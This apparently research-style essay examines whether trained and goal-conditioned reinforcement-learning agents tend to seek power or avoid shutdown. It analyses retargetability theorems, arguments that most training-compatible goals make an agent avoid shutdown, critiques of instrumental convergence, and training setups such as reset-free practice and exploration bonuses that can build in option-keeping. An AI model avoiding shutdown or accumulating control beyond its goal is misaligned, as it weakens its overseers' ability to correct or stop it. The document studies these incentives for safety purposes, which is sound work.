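*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner and Tadepalli, shows that optimality isn't essential to the theorems, which matters because trained policies are rarely optimal. A procedure that makes a choice based on a parameter, such as a reward function, is "retargetable" from one set of outcomes to another if, whenever a parameter setting leads to the first set, some rearrangement of that setting leads to the second. If n such rearrangements exist and all give different settings, then at least n times as many settings in each orbit favour the second set as favour the first.

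They illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, reduced to three outcomes: the player dies, eats a cherry or eats an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. Death has the highest utility in two of them, and one of the two survival outcomes does in the other four. A procedure that picks an outcome at random also meets the definition, but one that always picks death doesn't, because changing the parameter never changes its choice.

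A goal-conditioned policy fits this definition unusually well because its parameter is the goal, which the owner can change at any time without retraining. At the fork, replacing goal 1 with each of the other nine goals gives nine commands that all send a competent robot to the hub. The theorem then implies that at least nine times as many commands favour the hub as favour the door, which is what the table shows.

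Very different policies satisfy the same inequality. An obedient robot does, by taking the hub for nine commands and the door for one. So does a robot that always takes the hub. So does one that ignores its instructions and picks one of the ten goals at random, because whatever the command, it is nine times as likely to end up among goals 2 to 10 as at goal 1. Turner and Tadepalli describe a tendency across parameter settings, so finding out whether a particular policy is attached to the hub requires looking at what it does with goal 1, where the policies differ.

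Training for coverage matters to this argument because Turner and Tadepalli expect better exploration to make agents easier to redirect. Their example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with a key in the first room and a sword a few rooms away. If the key has the higher reward, an agent that collects one item can stay in the first room. If the two rewards are swapped, a capable agent leaves to get the sword. DQN, an early deep reinforcement-learning algorithm, still stays, because it never learns to leave the first room under any of the rewards they consider.

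By the same reasoning, broad coverage should increase the number of commands for which a robot successfully uses the hub, since a robot that had never learned the hub's passages would fail on nine of the ten goals. Coverage training could thus make the robot go to the hub more often across commands without changing its choice for goal 1. This is an increase in competence, but someone looking at a statistic pooled over all the commands could easily mistake it for a stronger preference for control.

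Turner and Tadepalli speculate that advanced reinforcement learning will, for most reward settings, train agents that seek power in the real world. This forecast is about reward settings in general, so it gives no reason to expect an agent to keep options that are useless for its actual goal.

### Goals that training leaves open

So far the robot has pursued the goal it was told to pursue. A trained network might have learned something else that merely looked the same during training. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, build on this possibility. They define the "training-compatible goal set" as all the reward functions under which the trained agent's behaviour in the training states is optimal, and they assume that the agent has learned one of these at random. Their argument then runs as follows:

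1. The agent arrives in a new state, where it can shut down or carry on. No state from training is reachable from there.
2. Training placed no constraint on the rewards of unseen states, so exchanging those rewards among themselves always gives another member of the set.
3. The agent collects the reward for shutdown once, but it can return to some of the other states again and again. If the discount factor is high enough, shutdown can be optimal only if its reward is higher than the reward of each of those states.
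4. Exchanging the reward for shutdown with that of any such state makes carrying on optimal. With n of these states there are n exchanges, so at least n out of every n + 1 goals in the set make the agent avoid shutdown.

With nine states to return to, the share is at least 90%. As an example of the third step, suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent can immediately enter a state and stay there forever. Staying is then worth ten times the state's reward. If shutdown has a reward of 1 and the state has a reward of 0.05, shutdown is better, because staying is worth only 0.5. Swapping the two rewards makes staying worth 10 and shutdown worth 0.05.

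Krakovna and Kramar illustrate the ambiguity with the video game CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so the rewards were compatible with either reaching the coin or reaching the end as the goal. When testers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

The argument changes when the goal is an explicit input. In Krakovna and Kramar's setting, the single learned goal is unknown. A goal-conditioned policy has learned a response to every command, so the natural counterpart of their set is a set of tables, each with a separate reward function for every commanded goal. If the robot practised goal 1 at the fork and learned to use the door, then the door is optimal for goal 1 in every table in the set. Swapping rewards to make the hub the better choice for goal 1 would produce a table outside the set.

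Varying the goal also removes some of the ambiguity. If a sampler had commanded positions all over the CoinRun level, running to the end would have failed on most commands, so training would have distinguished "go where you are told" from "go to the end". The policy could still learn habits that help with every command, and varying the goal wouldn't reveal them.

The argument holds better for pairs of state and goal that the robot never practised. A building with 500 positions has 250,000 pairs of position and goal, and a sampler can cover every position without covering most of the pairs. Krakovna and Kramar assume that no training state is reachable from the new one. That assumption fits a widely trained robot poorly in its own building, but much better if the owner moves it to a different building.

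Good behaviour in situations the robot has practised doesn't settle exactly what it values. Suppose the policy acts as if going through the hub were worth a small bonus b on top of its return, measured at the fork. Given goal 1, it still picks the door as long as b is below 0.139. In a new place where the hub route takes only four steps and is worth 0.656, any b above 0.073 sends it to the hub, although the door still has the higher return. A policy with b = 0.1 would therefore have a control-seeking disposition that never showed in training. But b = −0.1, a mild aversion to the hub, also fits everything the robot did at the fork, so compatibility with training gives no reason to expect one sign over the other. Practice on closer choices narrows the possible values of b. A policy that had learned to pick the door over the four-step hub route couldn't have a bonus above 0.073.

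Turner's objection is more fundamental: a trained policy may not optimise any such reward. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that they use "reward function" loosely when they treat it as a description of a trained agent's goals. They cite an earlier essay by Turner and note that rewards supply the updates that shape a network. These updates influence how the network behaves in new situations but don't ensure that it will keep maximising reward there. The network might instead have learned several rules of thumb that worked in training, with no single quantity that all its choices maximise.

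CoinRun shows why this matters for Krakovna and Kramar's random draw. If the rewards of unseen states were arbitrary, most draws would send the agent to some arbitrary part of the altered level. The real agent ran to the end, which would be only one possibility among many. The simpler explanation is that the agent repeated what had worked in training. The argument can fairly be defended as predicting only that the agent would carry on instead of shutting down, and running to the end is a way of carrying on. But then the evidence for carrying on comes from what the agent learned to do, and the count of reward functions adds little. Krakovna and Kramar list the random choice of goal, and the assumption that the agent learns a goal at all, among the simplifications that future work should relax.

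The objection also weakens the reassuring conclusion about the fork. Even if the reward makes the door optimal for goal 1, the network may not take it, particularly in places unlike those where it was trained. The calculation shows which behaviour is optimal for the goal, and so what would count as a departure from it.

### How much convergence predicts

"Instrumental convergence" is the idea that some means, such as power, are useful for so many goals that we can expect agents to pursue them even if we don't know the agents' goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) tests this idea with an agent that maximises expected utility and assigns random utilities to the possible outcomes. The randomness favours no outcome in advance and allows every pattern of preferences except indifference between all outcomes. In Tarsney's simplest sense, one situation gives more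 power than another if it offers every probability distribution over outcomes that the other offers, plus some more. Such an agent is then strictly more likely to choose the situation that gives more power, though it isn't certain to.

The hub has more power in this sense if only the robot's final location matters. Suppose an agent's one favourite is drawn at random from the ten goals, and the agent tosses a coin when the routes tie. It takes the hub 95% of the time, because it always goes there for nine of the goals and goes there half the time for goal 1. If we know its favourite is goal 1, the probability falls to 50%, or to zero if the agent also cares about arriving early, as a discounting robot does.

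Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of situations by power could predict the choices of random agents. Suppose an agent faces ten outcomes and can either rule one out, leaving the other nine equally likely, or raise one to a probability of 25%, leaving the rest at about 8% each. An agent that likes every outcome but one should rule that one out, which gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of 0.92. An agent that likes only one outcome should raise its probability, for an expected utility of 0.25 instead of 0.11. Both agents seek useful control over the outcome, but which option gives them more of it depends on what they want.

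Tarsney expects convergence to be more predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. If gaining such power has no downside, it is at least as good as any alternative for every agent of this kind. He makes an exception for agents whose prospects are very good without it, or for whom gaining it has serious downsides. The robot with goal 1 is such an exception. The hub would give it complete control over which of the ten goals it reaches, but the door gets it to goal 1 sooner.

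Other philosophers have complained that "power is useful" is close to true by definition. Tarsney replies that his results also show when agents will give something up or take risks to gain power. At the fork, how much risk a robot should take to reach the hub depends entirely on its goal. A robot sent to goal 7 should accept any risk short of certain failure, because the door is of no use for reaching that goal, while a robot sent to goal 1 should accept no risk as long as the door is safe.

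Thorstad (2026) is more sceptical in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, which mainly criticises the argument that power-seeking AI will permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad distinguishes the claim that something would raise the chances of achieving many goals from the claim that many agents would pursue it. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad would rob a bank, because Thorstad also cares about other things. A simpler version of this difference appears in the fork. If the door is a trap 5% of the time, the hub raises the chance of reaching goal 1 from 95% to 100%. The best policy still takes the door, which has a value of 0.693 against the hub's 0.590, because the hub takes too much extra time to justify the added safety.

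Thorstad also objects to the counting itself. His example replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. With enough states in Dreamland, the theorem of Turner and colleagues implies that going in is optimal under most reward functions. If we accept this, designers have an easy way to keep agents harmless. We could object that the states in Dreamland are much alike and that a sensible agent would value them alike, but that would mean giving up the counting that made shutdown look unattractive.

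The same trick reverses the majority at the fork. If we add twenty empty side rooms behind the one-way door and count them as possible goals, the best policy takes the door for 21 of the 30 goals, whereas before it went to the hub for nine out of ten. The best policy for each of the original ten goals does not change. The majority depends on how someone divides the world into places, so it is a poor basis for a claim about what a policy is disposed to do.

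Thorstad's remaining objection is that an agent maximises the values it has, not rearrangements of them. Most rearrangements would favour staying switched on, but that tells us little about an agent whose values favour shutdown, unless it could easily have ended up with the rearranged values. That depends on how the agent learns and what it was trained on, and Turner and colleagues' model includes neither.

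This objection applies only partly to goal-conditioned policies, because the owner can rearrange the values by naming another goal. If every goal is equally likely, the count fairly summarizes how often the robot will use the hub. But once the owner has named goal 1 and left the room, the other nine commands don't affect the best route. If the robot has learned that the door is quick and safe but still goes to the hub, the cause must be how it was trained.

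## Training conditions that make keeping options open pay

The door is the best route to goal 1 if the robot sees its goal from the first step, keeps it until the episode ends and starts every episode afresh, as in the method of Pitis and colleagues. If a designer changes one of these conditions, or adds a certain kind of term to the reward, the hub can become the better route even for goal 1. The robot would then keep its options open because training rewarded it for doing so. Whether it continues to do so when given a single fixed goal depends largely on whether it can tell from its inputs that the situation differs from training. The values for the fork below are calculated for optimal behaviour, not measured in trained robots.

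### A goal the robot can't see yet

Suppose the owner reveals which of the ten goals the robot must reach only after its first move, so the robot has to choose a route without knowing the goal. It should choose the route with the higher average value over the ten goals, which is 0.073 for the door and 0.590 for the hub. A vague command has a similar effect. If the command means goal 1 with probability q, the door is worth 0.729q, and the hub remains the better choice until q exceeds 0.81.

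A hidden goal gives the robot a reason to keep its options open only if the robot will learn more about the goal in time to use the information. If nobody ever reveals the goal and the robot has time for only one trip, the hub is worth 0.1 · 0.590 = 0.059, less than the door's 0.073.

One can find this condition in a training configuration by comparing what the policy receives with what the reward function checks. Signs include a delayed or masked goal input, or a policy that receives only a loose description of the goal while the reward function tests for an exact state.

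The habit of going to the hub shouldn't persist if some training episodes showed the goal at the fork, because the policy then had to learn to go to the hub when it doesn't know the goal and to the door when it sees goal 1. If training always hid the goal at the fork, the policy has never practised choosing there with goal 1 visible. It might still go to the hub, but its training doesn't determine what it will do.

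### A goal that may change on the way

Now let the robot see goal 1 at the fork, but let the program redraw the goal with probability h after the first move, uniformly from all ten. A robot that took the door still succeeds if the program leaves the goal alone (probability 1 − h) or happens to draw goal 1 again (probability h/10). Therefore

door = 0.729 · (1 − h + h/10) = 0.729 · (1 − 0.9h),

hub = 0.590.

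The two are equal when 1 − 0.9h = 0.81, which gives h = 0.19/0.9 ≈ 0.21. Above that, the hub is the better route for a robot whose current goal is goal 1. With n goals and a detour of d extra steps, the threshold is

h = (1 − γ^d) / (1 − 1/n).

Under this formula, broadening the goal distribution lowers the threshold from 0.38 with two goals to 0.19 with infinitely many, but going from ten goals to a million changes it very little. The discount factor matters much more, as it did with the trap behind the door. With γ = 0.99 and ten goals, the threshold is about 0.02.

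The learning algorithm also has to take the change into account, and the usual one doesn't. A record in the replay buffer has room for one goal, and the standard update moves Q(s,a,g) towards

r + γ · max Q(s′,a′,g),

with the same g on both sides. That values the next state as if goal 1 were permanent, so the door gets its full 0.729 at any h. Hindsight relabelling has the same effect, because it writes a single substitute goal into the whole record. The hub wins only if the program values the next state by the new goal, or if it adds up the rewards the robot collected before and after the change. This can happen without anyone intending it. If the goal is simply part of the observation, the next observation already contains the new goal, and an ordinary update will use it.

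The two things to look for in the configuration are whether the interval for redrawing goals is shorter than the episode and which goal the program uses to value the next state. A higher-level controller that sets a new subgoal every few steps also counts as redrawing the goal.

Behavior learned this way should persist even when the goal is fixed. At the fork, a robot with goal 1 receives the same inputs whether or not the goal might change, so a policy trained with h = 0.5 can't adjust its choice when the goal is fixed. We should expect it to take the hub even though the door now gives more reward. This is a control-seeking disposition, even though taking the hub was the right choice in training. Designers could avoid this by adding an input that marks some goals as final and training the policy on both kinds of goal. Further training with h = 0 should also gradually remove the behavior.

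### Practice without resets

Returning a physical robot to its starting position after every attempt takes human labour, so many researchers train robots without resets. The robot then starts each new goal from wherever the last one left it. *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) describes methods in which the robot learns to undo what it has done, and others that choose tasks whose end states are good starting points for other tasks.

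Suppose goal 1 at the fork is a counter with two sides. A robot that comes through the door ends up on a side with no way out, while one that comes through the hub ends up on the other side, five steps from any other goal. After each success, the program draws one of the nine other goals. If the robot gets credit for only one further goal, the hub is worth 0.590 + 0.590² ≈ 0.939, compared with 0.729 for the door. If the goals continue forever, the hub is worth 1.442.

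These figures assume that the program carries value across the boundary between goals. There are three ways to treat the last step before the switch:

- The program can cut the value there and count only the reward received so far. The hub is then worth 0.590, and the door wins.
- It can carry on with the value of the last state for the old goal. Standing at goal 1 is equally good for goal 1 on either side of the counter, so the door still wins.
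- It can use the value of the last state for the new goal. Only this gives the robot a reason to come by the hub.

*Intelligent Switching in Reset-Free RL* (Patil, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) takes the second approach. The agent alternates between a task goal and a return to the start, and at each switch the program values the current state by the old goal. The researchers argue that cutting this value would make the estimates for one goal depend on how the agent behaves under the other, so the learning targets would be inconsistent. Because the value depends only on the old goal, the policy also earns no credit for leaving itself well placed for the next one. A system can therefore train without resets and still have no incentive to keep options open.

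*Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) removes timed resets and moves the goal only when the robot reaches it. In a setup like this, if the observation includes the goal's position, value carries over from one goal to the next by default.

In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) show that the treatment of episode boundaries changes how trained agents behave, although their agents had only one task. In one example, an agent can wait for no reward or jump into a trap, which gives a reward of 1 for the jump and −1 on every later step. If rewards after the time limit don't count, the best plan is to wait and jump on the last step. If they do count, with γ = 0.99, jumping has a value of −98, so waiting is better. A simulated one-legged hopper that could see how much time it had left learned to throw itself forward at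 the end of its run, since falling then didn't matter. When Pardo and colleagues instead included value past the limit, a hopper trained in 200-step episodes kept going for at least a million steps.

Cutting value doesn't always make an agent careless, however. In *ReBound*, Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026) trained a small racing car in which a separate controller takes over after a collision and gets the car driving again. Most methods of this type cut the value at the collision, as if the car could never earn anything afterwards. Because the car earns reward for speed, the cut acts as a hidden penalty on collisions, and the penalty is larger when recovery is quicker. An observer might mistake the resulting caution for a wish to keep options open. If the reward were −1 per step, as in many goal-reaching tasks, the same cut would make collisions attractive, because they would end the per-step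 penalties.

Agents may not learn to keep options open even when doing so would help them. In *REVERSAL-BENCH*, Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) varied how easily an agent could enter states it could never leave. In one simulation, a robot arm repositioned objects on a table. As the goals moved closer to the edge, the share of test runs that ended beyond recovery rose from 10% to 95% for agents trained without resets. It stayed at zero for agents trained with resets, and also when a shelf within the arm's reach caught whatever fell. If each step carries a 0.1% chance of an irreversible mistake, fewer than 1% of agents have avoided one after 5,000 steps, and a trapped agent gets no more practice at the choice that trapped it. Methods with learned undo behaviours also failed in a simpler navigation task. One method that plans with a learned model of the world eventually found a safe way past the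 trap in that task, after falling into it during exploration.

Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CRONOS*, come closest to testing whether training without resets leaves a lasting habit. They fine-tuned large pretrained robot models to follow instructions to put an object on a receptacle, with a new instruction every 80 steps. The objective stated in the paper sums rewards across successive tasks. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99, a reward 80 steps away counts for 45% of its value. That would give the policy a substantial reason to leave objects within reach, provided the program doesn't cut off the return when the instruction changes. The pseudocode computes returns over stretches of 160 steps, or two tasks, and doesn't specify a cutoff between them.

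Resetting the scene less often made learning harder at first. One model's success rate was 65% with a reset before every task, 37% with a reset every four tasks, and zero with a reset every 32. But when Wu and colleagues gave the policies four tasks in a row, those trained with a reset every four tasks did better from the second task onwards than those trained conventionally. On the second task of a familiar sequence, the same model succeeded 40% of the time, compared with 26% after conventional training.

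The policies may have left the table in a better state for the next task, or they may have been better at handling clutter. I lean towards the second explanation, because they also did better on single tasks that began with objects crowded together (59% against 55% for the same model, and 64% against 55% for another). To test which explanation is right, one policy could carry out the first task and the other policy the second.

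A "no resets" setting in a configuration therefore doesn't settle whether training rewards keeping options open. That depends on the flag that marks the end of an episode, and on whether the code treats a change of goal as an end, a time-out or an ordinary step. Published descriptions may not help much, since *Learning to Locomote* (2020) describes the treatment of time limits as "often overlooked or left undocumented". If the code carries value from one goal to the next, the policy should still keep its options open when tested on a fixed goal, just as it would with changing goals, because nothing in the robot's inputs indicates that no further goal will follow.

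### Reward for tasks that might come later

Some researchers want agents to keep options open. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, address the problem that a reward for carrying a box across a room doesn't mention the vase in the way. Their idea is that damage matters because someone may want other things done in the same place afterwards. They therefore add a second reward,

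r_aux(s) = β · D(s) · Σ F(i) · V*_i(s),

where F(i) is the probability of future task i and V*_i(s) is the best return on that task for an agent that starts it in state s. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that, and β sets the weight of future tasks against the current one. Each future task is to reach some state, and its value is γ to the power of the number of steps needed.

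In the example with the two-sided counter, a robot that reaches goal 1 through the door can do only one of the ten possible future tasks, the one it has just completed, so its average future value is 0.1. If it comes through the hub, the average is 0.63. If we count only the reward on arrival, the hub becomes the better route once β exceeds about 0.46. The smaller rewards along the way lower that threshold. Training therefore rewards the robot for taking the slower route even though the policy knows its goal and the goal never changes.

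Krakovna and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds, including one where a box blocked the way to the goal. An agent without the extra reward took the shortest path and pushed the box into a corner, where nobody could move it again. An agent with the extra reward took a slightly longer path and left the box movable. A simpler bonus for being able to return to the starting state didn't help, because every solution made returning impossible, so the agent lost the bonus whichever path it took.

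The reward also had an unwanted effect in a grid world with a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a person who will eat it. No future task can involve the dish once it is eaten, so the agent went out of its way to take it off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. They prevent it by comparing how well the agent could do each future task with how well it could have done that task if it had done nothing. In a deterministic environment, the reward counts the smaller of the two values for each task. The agent therefore loses reward if it destroys an option that would otherwise have survived, but gains nothing from having more options than it would have had by doing nothing. With this correction, the agent left the sushi alone and still avoided the side effects.

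A goal-conditioned value function already provides the main ingredient of this reward, and Krakovna and colleagues used a learned one in one version of their method. That version was less reliable than exact calculation, but on the hardest puzzle it caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three when there was no extra reward. In a training configuration, this reward would appear as a term that averages a value function over sampled goals, possibly under a name such as "reachability" or "attainable utility". It also matters whether the term includes the comparison with inaction, because without it the policy has a reason to extend its control as well as preserve it.

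Of the training conditions considered here, this one gives the strongest reason to expect the disposition to persist. The policy learned it with a known, fixed goal, as in the later test, and removing the extra reward after training doesn't change the network's weights.

### A bonus for varied actions

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds a bonus to the reward at each step, equal to α times the entropy of the policy's choice of action, so the bonus is larger when the policy acts less predictably. This can sound like a reward for keeping options open, and it is connected to uncertainty about the goal.

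Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, consider an agent that has a belief about its target but never sees it, and that keeps trying from a fresh start until it succeeds. If the policy produces the right behaviour with probability π, the agent needs 1/π attempts on average. The policy that minimises the expected number of attempts chooses each target in proportion to the square root of its probability. For two targets with probabilities of 64% and 36%, the agent should try them 57% and 43% of the time, which takes 1.96 attempts on average. If it always tried the likelier one, it would never succeed in 36% of cases. Eysenbach and Levine prove that, when some policy can produce this mixture of behaviour, training with an entropy bonus and a suitable reward yields the same solution.

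This variety occurs between attempts. Within one attempt, the agent can commit completely to a single target, because all the others will be available again in the next attempt. The result also assumes that the agent doesn't remember its failures. With a memory, it could try the second target after failing at the first.

Eysenbach and Levine also show that training with an entropy bonus is equivalent to preparing for an adversary who can alter the reward within limits, and *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021) extends this to changes in how the environment behaves. A policy trained this way may be able to reach a goal by several routes, which helps if one is blocked, but this doesn't mean the policy favors states from which it could pursue other goals.

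At the fork, the new objective rewards varied actions even when they don't widen the robot's reach. Suppose that α = 0.1, with entropy in nats, and that the robot has goal 1 and time for one trip. The best policy takes each route with probability proportional to exp(Q/α), so the robot goes through the door about 80% of the time and through the hub about 20%. The hub's nine passages to other goals add only about 0.001 to its value, since the robot would lose too much by taking them. Now suppose the hub also has eight idle switches, and the robot can flip any one of them as it passes without losing time. The switches lead nowhere, but they give the robot eight equally good next moves, which adds 0.9 · 0.1 · ln 8 ≈ 0.187 to the hub's value. The robot now chooses the hub 62% of the time. If the switches were in the corridor behind the door instead, the robot would choose the door more often,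 even though that route leads away from nine of its ten goals.

In a configuration, the bonus usually appears as an "entropy coefficient" or a "temperature". Its effect depends on where it enters the calculation. Soft actor-critic, Skew-Fit's learning algorithm, includes future entropy in the value of a state, so the bonus can lead the policy toward states with many equivalent actions. Wu and colleagues used PPO, which normally applies the bonus only to the choice of action in states the agent has already visited, and they set the bonus to zero.

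Eysenbach and Levine note that many researchers train with the bonus and then evaluate the policy without randomness. Removing the randomness eliminates the random detours but not an attraction that training has built into the values. A robot that always takes the higher-value action goes through the door every time when there are no switches. When the switches are in the hub, it goes through the hub every time, up from 62% when it was still acting at random. Reducing α to zero before training ends, and training long enough for the values to adjust, should remove the attraction.

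## Exploration rewards that remain in the finished policy

Designers often add an exploration bonus to the task reward of the same policy they later deploy. If the bonus is still large when training stops, the finished policy may keep making detours to rarely seen states and perform worse on its task. Of the ways a coverage incentive could change a policy's behavior at test time, this one has the best experimental support.

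### Why the bonus doesn't fade in time

The simplest exploration bonus for a state is c/√n, where n is the number of visits to that state so far and c sets the bonus's weight relative to the task reward. After 100 visits the bonus is a tenth of c, and it approaches zero as visits to every state grow without limit. In that limit, the best policy for the combined reward is also the best policy for the task, so in theory a designer can leave the bonus in place and let it shrink during training.

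The bonus can take a long time to shrink enough, even at the fork. Suppose the robot has goal 1, and entering the hub adds a bonus worth c/√n at the fork, where n is the number of visits to the hub. The robot has used the door so often that the door's bonus is negligible. The door is then worth 0.729 and the hub 0.590 + c/√n, so the door becomes the better route after about 52 visits to the hub if c = 1, but only after about 1,300 if c = 5. These visits shrink the bonus in only one state, and a robot with a camera or many joints has far more states than it could ever visit.

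Making the bonus fade faster can forfeit the theoretical guarantees of reaching the optimal policy. Whitney, Bloesch and colleagues (2021), in *Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, note that those guarantees require a bonus that shrinks more slowly than 1/n and is larger than the ones practitioners use. They also point out that many programs calculate the bonus when the agent visits a state and store it in the replay buffer as part of the reward. Later updates then reward the policy for visiting states that are no longer novel.

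Visit counts are of little use when the agent rarely sees exactly the same state twice, so many systems estimate novelty instead. In random network distillation (RND), one network learns to predict the output of a second network with random, fixed weights. The prediction error is large in unfamiliar states and serves as the bonus. Mark, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Pretraining for Online RL*, tracked this bonus in a simulated task where a robot hand relocates an object and in AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot crosses a maze. The bonus didn't approach zero in either task, and in AntMaze it rose during training, which surprised them. The robot may have been reaching new parts of the maze. The program also continually rescaled the rewards to keep their size consistent, which can enlarge a shrinking signal and may have contributed to the rise.

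Some exploration bonuses aren't meant to fade during training. An episodic bonus rewards states that are new within the current episode and resets when the next one begins, so it can be as large at the end of training as at the start.

### A second policy from the same data

An exploration bonus affects both the data the agent collects and the policy that learns from it. Mark and colleagues separated these effects with a procedure they call offline retraining. They had one policy explore with the bonus, then trained a new policy from scratch on all the recorded data, using only the task reward and without letting it act in the environment during training.

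They illustrate this with what they call a somewhat exaggerated example. A point moves on a plane and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal on the far side of a wall. A hundred demonstrations take it over the top of the wall, but the way underneath is much shorter. A policy trained with implicit Q-learning (IQL), an algorithm that can learn from recorded data before it starts to practise, kept to the long route because it tried little else. With a count bonus and c = 5, the point covered much more of the plane and sometimes reached the goal from below. But the policy itself got worse, because so many places were still unexplored that the best policy for the combined reward didn't seek the goal at all. A policy retrained on the same data without the bonus found the shortest path, although none of the recorded runs had followed it exactly.

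The larger tests used RND as the bonus. The table compares three existing algorithms with the full procedure of exploring with a bonus and then retraining without it. Cal-QL and IQL both start from recorded data, while RLPD learned these tasks from practice alone.

| Tasks | Starting algorithm | Its score | Score with the full procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six manipulation tasks | IQL, no bonus | 66.7 | 84.3 |
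| Six manipulation tasks | Cal-QL, no bonus | 65.6 | 75.0 |
| Two locomotion tasks with sparse reward | RLPD with bonus | 27.5% | 73% |

The average gains of 26.4% over IQL and 14.3% over Cal-QL combine the benefit of broader data with the benefit of removing the bonus afterwards. They don't measure the bias, because neither algorithm had a bonus to remove. The gains were also uneven, and on one kitchen task Cal-QL's score fell from 85 to 71.6 with the full procedure.

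The locomotion result comes closer to measuring the bias because both policies were trained with a bonus. But the retraining also replayed successful steps more often, which probably helped because success was so rare. The scores are averages over few runs, and results vary widely between runs.

Mark and colleagues have better evidence from IQL, where they compared the policy trained with the bonus to one retrained without it on exactly the data the first policy had collected. The bonus usually helped, and retraining without it could improve the policy further. On the task of relocating an object, IQL alone scored 23, the policy trained with the bonus scored lower, and the retrained policy scored 61, so the collected data were good enough to train a better policy than the one that collected them.

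Primacy bias can't be the main reason retraining helps. Networks can overfit to their earliest data and then learn poorly from later data, so retraining might help simply because a network that starts from scratch avoids this problem. But when the researchers retrained a policy from scratch with the bonus still in the reward, frozen at its current values, it did substantially worse than the policy retrained from scratch on the task reward alone.

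The results of retraining also depend on the algorithm. When Mark and colleagues used TD3, a standard algorithm without special safeguards for actions missing from the data, its value estimates exploded and the new policy failed on both tasks they tried. Anyone using retraining to diagnose a leftover bonus has to rule out this kind of failure.

### Separate policies during training

A designer can also keep the two roles apart from the start. The method of Whitney and colleagues, DEEP, trains a task policy on the task reward and an exploration policy on the bonus, both from the same replay buffer. During training the agent chooses actions with probability proportional to

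π_task(a|s) · π_explore(a|s),

so it favours actions that are both novel and plausible for the task. At test time it uses π_task alone.

In a 40 by 40 grid with one goal, each learner received 20 episodes of data from a skilled policy. A standard learner without an exploration bonus quickly found the best route, while one with the bonus added to its reward kept exploring during evaluation. DEEP's task policy learned as fast as the standard learner without the bonus, even though DEEP's agent explored far more during training than either of the other learners.

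They then ran soft actor-critic on four simulated control tasks, at least one of them goal-conditioned. Adding a bonus to the reward significantly hurt performance on two tasks and made no difference on the other two. In harder versions with sparse rewards and restricted starting positions, the bonus helped on two tasks and hurt on two. DEEP never did worse than soft actor-critic alone. In another test, they learned separate value functions for the task and the bonus but trained one policy to maximise their sum. This did no better than an ordinary bonus. Learning separate value functions therefore doesn't guarantee an unbiased policy.

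*Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration* (Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar division, except that its exploration policy learns from the sum of both rewards and collects all the data. In Hallway, one of the paper's test environments, exploration conflicts with staying put. The agent has to walk along a corridor to a goal cell and remain there, and in some versions the corridor continues beyond the goal. The agent earns 1 point for every ten steps it spends at the goal and loses 0.01 points for each step it moves right or stands still.

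The results in Hallway were mixed. With 20 empty cells beyond the goal and a count bonus, the separate task policy had an average return of 0.70 during training, compared with 0.55 for a policy trained on the combined reward. With a bonus for prediction errors, the task policy averaged 0.53 and the combined-reward policy 0.78. The researchers attribute the unstable results to the task policy having to learn from behaviour unlike its own.

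Most of the policies trained on the combined reward, and some of the separate task policies, reached the goal but then shuttled between it and the cell to its left. The exploration bonus can't be the whole explanation for this failure to stay at the goal, because some of these policies never received one. Schäfer and colleagues suspect that the agents rarely discovered the reward for staying because standing still carries a small penalty. Over ten steps, staying earns a net 0.9 and shuttling loses 0.05, but an agent learns this only after taking the penalty for all ten steps.

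The same researchers stabilised learning by penalising differences between the exploration policy and the task policy. The task policy keeps its own objective if the penalty applies only to the exploration policy. But a penalty on the task policy pulls it towards behaviour shaped by the exploration bonus, so some of the bias could return even though the bonus never appears in the task policy's reward.

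A third design makes the strength of exploration adjustable. Whitney and colleagues describe Never Give Up, an agent from 2020 that trains policies with different bonus scales, including a task policy. One network can represent many such policies if it takes the bonus scale β as an extra input, much as a goal-conditioned policy takes its goal. The network then learns Q(s,a,β) for a reward of r + β · bonus, and the owner sets β to zero when only the task matters. At the fork with goal 1, a well-trained network would take the door at β = 0 but might take the hub at β = 1. The deployed policy's behaviour therefore depends on which β the owner uses and on whether the network learned to distinguish between values of β.

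*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that training a policy on a changing novelty signal is needlessly inefficient, and instead uses a tree search guided by uncertainty to explore.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Most of the direct evidence for the bias dates from 2021 to 2023, but newer work still treats it as a problem. For example, *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a persistent bonus may bias trained policies away from optimal solutions. But recent experiments show that removing the bonus can do harm.

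Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, trained agents on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where agents rarely earn any points without a bonus. In one condition, they steadily reduced the RND bonus until it reached zero halfway through training. The agents did well at first, but their scores dropped rapidly as the bonus approached zero and never recovered. Once the bonus was gone, the agents were rewarded only for the task, but they apparently still needed the bonus to earn points.

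Another approach gives the bonus but subtracts it at the end of the episode, so that it can't change which policy is best. Because later rewards are discounted, the deduction must equal the original bonus divided by the discount factor once for every step in between. For a bonus given on the first step of a 1,000-step episode with γ = 0.99, the deduction is about 23,000 times as large as the bonus, and agents trained with this approach never scored a point.

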